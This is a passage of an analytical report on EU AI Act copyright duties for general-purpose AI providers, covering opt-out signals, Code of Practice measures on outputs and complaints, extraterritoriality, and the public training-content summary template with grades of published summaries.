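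- It does little for music and films, which people mostly get from places other than the open web.

COMMUNIA wanted signatories to follow all standardised machine-readable signals equally. It also argued that a new reservation should keep a work out of future training without forcing companies to remove it from existing models, which it considered technically infeasible.

Developers want fewer signals. In *Copyright & AI*, published by a technology industry project, De Champris (2026) argues that compulsory unstandardised protocols would fragment the web and raise costs. De Champris also notes that websites routinely strip metadata from files such as images, and that metadata can't reliably show who owns a work. These are good reasons not to rely on metadata alone, but poor reasons to ignore metadata that the crawler has found.

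The industry has since dealt with the first weakness on COMMUNIA's list. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a shared robots.txt signal, and Anthropic, whose engineer wrote the specification, said it had started work on it. A site names a purpose, AI training, where it would normally name a crawler, and can then refuse training on all or some of its pages (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

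Microsoft plans to honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google from early 2027. The other two have given no date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and promises to keep its existing controls.

The specification is still a draft, and RFC 9309 lets a crawler ignore rules addressed to a name it doesn't recognise. The Code therefore probably does not yet oblige signatories to follow the signal. But a site that uses the signal has expressed a clear machine-readable reservation, so copyright law may already protect the site. The news site should add the signal now and keep separate rules for individual crawlers until companies support it.

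### The missing list of accepted protocols

The Commission planned to publish a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation assessed seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. According to de Champris, participants also disagreed at a first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission delayed the second. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list.

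The delay favours developers, because without a list the "generally agreed" part of Measure 1.3 requires nothing of them beyond following robots.txt. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a response to a separate Commission consultation on copyright, proposes a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry would help photographers who don't control the websites where their work appears, although someone would have to verify who owns each work.

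### Data that someone else collected

The Code's provisions on third-party data weakened the most during drafting. The first draft required "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a signatory signed a contract for a dataset, and encouraged the signatory to ask how the supplier had handled rights reservations. The third draft called only for reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. The final chapter drops this too, and notes only that copyright law still applies to data that others have scraped.

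Measures 1.2 and 1.3 cover a contractor that crawls on the signatory's behalf. But if a provider downloads an existing dataset that includes the news site's articles, neither measure applies. This is a serious omission, because Article 53(1)(c) does not distinguish between data a company crawled itself and data it got from someone else. A good policy should require suppliers to record when they collected each page and which signals they checked, and should exclude datasets without these records.

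### Measure 1.4: limit infringing outputs

Article 53(1)(c) does not mention model outputs, but Measure 1.4 of the Code requires proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". Signatories' terms must also prohibit infringing uses, though open-source providers only have to alert users to the prohibition in the documentation.

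The first draft of this measure encouraged signatories to make business customers promise to prevent repeated output that was "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. The second required best efforts to stop the model from learning works too closely. The third weakened this to reasonable efforts against memorisation that "repeatedly" led to infringement. The final text has no promise from customers, but it is stricter than the third draft because it drops the word "repeatedly".

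Several developers and civil society groups argued that the first version went beyond the Act, which requires a copyright policy only from model providers, not from companies that build on their models. That objection to the customer promise was reasonable, but it is much weaker against the final measure, because the Act requires a policy to comply with all EU copyright law, not just the rights reservations it specifically mentions.

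A copyright policy that covers data collection but not outputs now looks inadequate. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a claim by a German music rights society over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this was itself copying, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover it. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers. This was a first-instance ruling, and other courts may disagree.

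A provider can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from its training data, since models are more likely to memorise text that appears there many times. Before release, it can prompt the model with the openings of well-known works and check whether it continues them word for word. Any rightsholder can run the same test, which makes this kind of copying unusually easy to detect.

Filters can also block legal uses. COMMUNIA points out that quotation, parody and private copying may be lawful even when the output closely resembles a work. The words "in an infringing manner" formally protect these uses, but a filter that compares text can't detect the user's purpose. Providers should therefore focus their filters on long verbatim passages.

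The measure also leaves out live retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages to answer a question, because it covers only "training content". The crawling rules in Measures 1.2 and 1.3 are likewise about collecting data for training. But in *Like Company*, the Advocate General sees the greater risk of infringement in retrieval. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he considers that a chatbot is allowed to report only the facts from an article, but may infringe press publishers' rights if it gets the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so fully that readers no longer need the original.

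In Cornelißen's view, the chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective countermeasures. A provider with its own chatbot should therefore add rules on retrieval that the Code does not require. He suggests limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing answers with the original article.

### Measure 1.5: handle complaints

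The Act gives downstream providers a right to complain to the Commission about a model provider, but creates no similar procedure for rightsholders. Measure 1.5 requires signatories to name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders and their representatives. Signatories must handle complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", but may refuse to act on those that are manifestly unfounded or repeat an earlier one. The lack of a fixed deadline is a weakness, since downstream providers get answers to information requests within 14 days. A provider could set the same limit in its own policy.

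The complaint procedure covers only breaches of the copyright chapter. If the news site complains that the provider ignored its metadata, the provider can reply that the Code did not require it to read TDMRep. The site would then have to sue, and its server logs would show only that the crawler had visited, not that the provider had used the articles for training. The training-content summary may help the site prove that use.

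### Does the duty cover training outside the EU?

Many providers train their models in the United States or China. Recital 106 of the AI Act states that the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the training takes place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards.

Copyright is territorial, meaning each country's law governs copying on its own territory. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, examines the problem in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports his view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity. At the *Like Company* hearing, Google argued that Hungarian law could not apply to training done elsewhere, according to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*.

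The objection is correct about copyright liability. A recital can't turn copying in Texas into an infringement of German copyright, so a publisher could not win damages in Germany for that copying alone.

The argument that EU copyright law does not apply to training abroad is less convincing against the policy duty, which is a condition for selling a model in the EU. The EU often regulates how companies make products abroad if they want to sell them in Europe. Article 53(1)(c) also refers to reservations "expressed" under the directive, and a website can express one wherever the crawler's servers are. The counterargument is that a policy to comply with EU law need not cover acts to which that law does not apply. A court could accept this, since the article does not mention foreign training, but such a ruling would defeat the purpose the legislators stated in the recital.

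The Code is consistent with treating the two questions separately. It tells signatories to check national copyright law before they copy anything in a member state, but it sets no geographical limit on its crawling rules. A provider that trains in Texas should therefore respect the news site's reservation if it wants to sell the model in Europe, even though the site probably couldn't sue the provider for the copying in an EU court.

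## Publishing the summary of training content

A news site might suspect that a provider trained on its articles but be unable to prove it. The site would look first at the training-content summary, which Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to make public.

### Why the Code leaves the summary out

The Act makes the AI Office responsible for the template but leaves the summary's level of detail to codes of practice. In slides presented to Working Group 1 on 17 January 2025, the Office explained that the template would set the minimum content for all providers (European AI Office, *Template for summary of training data*, 2025). The Code could add voluntary commitments on detail, but the final version contains none.

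It was probably better to set the level of detail in the template than in the Code, because Meta and other companies that refused to sign the Code could otherwise have argued for publishing less. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the template as mandatory and as the only guidance for summaries of training content.

Working Group 1 therefore had a small part. Its participants could email comments of up to 500 words by noon on 31 January. The AI Office had already received more than 430 responses to a wider consultation in the summer of 2024, and 111 stakeholders commented on the template itself. The Office planned to adopt the template by the end of June 2025, but the Commission published it on 24 July, nine days before the duty began to apply.

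### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts.

The first part of the summary identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types of content, the languages and the latest date of collection for the training data as a whole. For each modality, the provider ticks one of three size ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

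The second part covers the sources of the data, and the level of detail depends on the type of source:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which modalities |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
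| Data scraped by or for the provider | Crawlers and their behaviour, collection period, types of site, and a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it used prompts or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Other sources, such as digitised books | A description |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for one modality.

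In the third part, the provider describes how it removed illegal content and respected rights reservations, including the opt-out protocols it honoured. Where relevant, it must also cover the protocols honoured by the companies that supplied its datasets. The Code dropped its requirement to ask suppliers about this, but a provider still has to do so to fill in the template properly.

The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It does not have to cover web pages that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, unless the model learns from them.

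The provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Several models can share a summary only if the contents would be identical.

### How much detail is sufficient

Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should help copyright holders and others to enforce their rights, but it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. In January 2025 the AI Office described this as disclosing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

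Most of the changes after January favoured developers:

- The draft required the amount of data from each type of source. The final template requires only one range per modality for all sources together.
- The draft required the names of large private datasets bought from third parties. Providers can now keep these names to themselves unless they are already public.
- The draft had a separate item on removing works with reserved rights after collection, which the final version omits.

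One change went the other way, since the threshold for naming a public dataset fell from 5% to 3%.

Rightsholders had asked for a list of every work used. The European Federation of Journalists joined media and creative groups in criticising the published template in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025). Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, was happier with the scope but complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that broad ranges had replaced the precise figures it wanted.

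The European Commission replies that listing individual works would go beyond a "summary". This is a correct reading of the Act, and a list of billions of web pages would also be hard to produce. However, the reply doesn't explain why providers report size ranges instead of totals. A provider ticks the same box whether its model was trained on 11 trillion or 100 trillion tokens. A total for each type of source would still have been a summary.

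Developers objected to disclosing individual works, web addresses, processing methods or the exact mix of data, because this could help competitors or create security vulnerabilities. The Commission largely accepted the objection to disclosing the mix. It also requires developers to disclose very little about licensed data, reasoning that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about the use. This reasoning is less convincing for an individual journalist whose publisher signed the contract, since the journalist may not know about it.

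### Working out the list of domains

The list of scraped domains is the most important part of the template for most website owners. A large provider must list the top 10% of all domain names by amount of content scraped. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

Suppose a provider has scraped and trained on 2 million domains, and the news site ranks 150,000th.

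- **Large provider:** 10% of 2 million is 200,000, so the news site is on the list.
- **Small provider:** 5% would be 100,000, but the limit of 1,000 is lower, so the site is not on the list.
- **Small provider with only 8,000 domains:** 5% is 400, which is below the limit, so it lists 400.

The 1,000-domain limit takes effect when a company has scraped more than 20,000 domains. A small company that scrapes much of the web therefore has to disclose only a tiny fraction of its sources. The January draft excluded systemic-risk models from this concession, but the final template doesn't.

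MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. It may be unclear whether the rule means 10% of the domain names or the names that together supply 10% of the content. The two readings differ greatly because a few sites hold much of the web's content. As a rough model, suppose the amount of content on a domain is inversely proportional to its rank. The top *k* of *N* domains then hold about (ln *k* + 0.58) ÷ (ln *N* + 0.58) of the content. With 2 million domains, the top 200,000 would hold about 85% of the content and the top three would hold more than 10%, so on the second reading the provider could list only three names.

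The first reading is clearly better, because the alternative limit for small companies is a number of domain names, and the European Commission's FAQ describes the rule as covering the top 10% of all domains scraped.

The rule has two larger gaps. First, it covers only what the provider scraped or had someone scrape for it. If the provider took the news site's articles from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, it has to name only the archive. Second, the list gives only domain names like "example.com", so a writer whose blog is hosted on a big platform would find the platform's name but not the blog's.

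For domains outside the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they trained on content from a given site. This would help the news site with the small provider, but it is voluntary.

The confidentiality argument against the list is fairly weak. The template does not require the provider to rank the names or to state how much it took from each, so an alphabetical list would be enough. A competitor might find useful sources in it, but would not learn how the provider had weighted them.

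### The first five summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade summaries and tested it on the five they had found by 12 January 2026. They looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them.

The study broke the template down into 242 metrics, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. One researcher scored each metric 1, 0.5 or 0, giving more weight to important items, and a second checked the results.

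| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the summary required by the Act. The researchers included it because its structure resembled the template, so it may have scored low partly because it was written for another purpose.

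The most common faults were missing fields and information in the wrong place. Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data, Bria omitted its contact details, and SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers for information about its datasets. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows privacy law. The researchers also struggled to find the summaries because providers have no common place to publish them.

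Five summaries are too few to generalise from, and the four labelled ones came from small or open projects with less to hide. Bria could easily score highly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost nothing. The framework also treats optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can comply fully and still lose marks. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so a well-written false summary could score highly.

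The overall percentages are also less precise than they look. Blankvoort and colleagues describe them as averages of the section scores, but Bielik's section scores for usefulness average about 83%, which would be a B+ rather than a C+. The grades are still precise enough to separate Apertus from Phi-4.

### What the large providers have published since

During the first year, the large developers mostly carried on as before. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google described their data only very briefly in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it.

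The timing of the summaries supports this. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before enforcement began. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. The tracker also listed 46 models that the lab thinks need a summary but for which the lab found none.

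| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D to D+ | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

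The last column is preliminary. Google, for example, uses one summary for a family of models, so it may believe it has covered some of the 14. Even so, signing the Code does not reliably predict whether a developer publishes a summary. The tracker has no summary from IBM, WRITER, ServiceNow or Almawave, which all signed, but has several from Meta and ByteDance, which did not. Small European developers such as Pleias got the best grades.

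In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the domains it scraped, which is the most serious fault in the summaries. Most named Common Crawl but not which dated version they used, so readers can't tell which pages it contained. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners couldn't block them by name. The lab credits Anthropic and Mistral with publishing separate summaries for related models, which often reveal real differences.

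OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is a good example of the newer documents. It is seven pages long and follows the template's headings. OpenAI ticks the top size range for text, images, audio and video. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives only types of site, such as "legal and government resources". The only dataset it names is Common Crawl.

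Several other answers are hard to interpret. OpenAI ticks a box it added itself, marked "other", instead of "yes" or "no" for whether it has licences from rightsholders. It denies training on users' interactions with the model, then states in the next field that it may train on their interactions with ChatGPT. It also says its crawled data starts in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so some of that data probably came from someone else's crawl.

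The news site would still learn from the summary that OpenAI says it applies robots.txt rules for its crawler, GPTBot, to public datasets as well as to its own crawling, where those signals are available. OpenAI does not mention page metadata, where the site put its reservation, so the site should add a rule for GPTBot to its robots.txt file, though this may not affect models that OpenAI has already trained.

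### Is a description of websites enough?

A provider that scraped the web and named no domains in its summary has most likely breached Article 53(1)(d). The template requires a list of domain names, gives "example.com" as the format and suggests a downloadable file. A description of the kinds of site belongs in a separate field. The provider could cite the explanatory notice, which describes the disclosure as being in "summarised narrative form", but this defence is weak given the template's specific requirements.

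Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal requests about copyright, so at least some of the August information requests probably concern the summary as well as the copyright policy. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool.

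The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections. It doesn't need access to the training data to tell that the list of domains is missing, because anyone can see that from the published summary.
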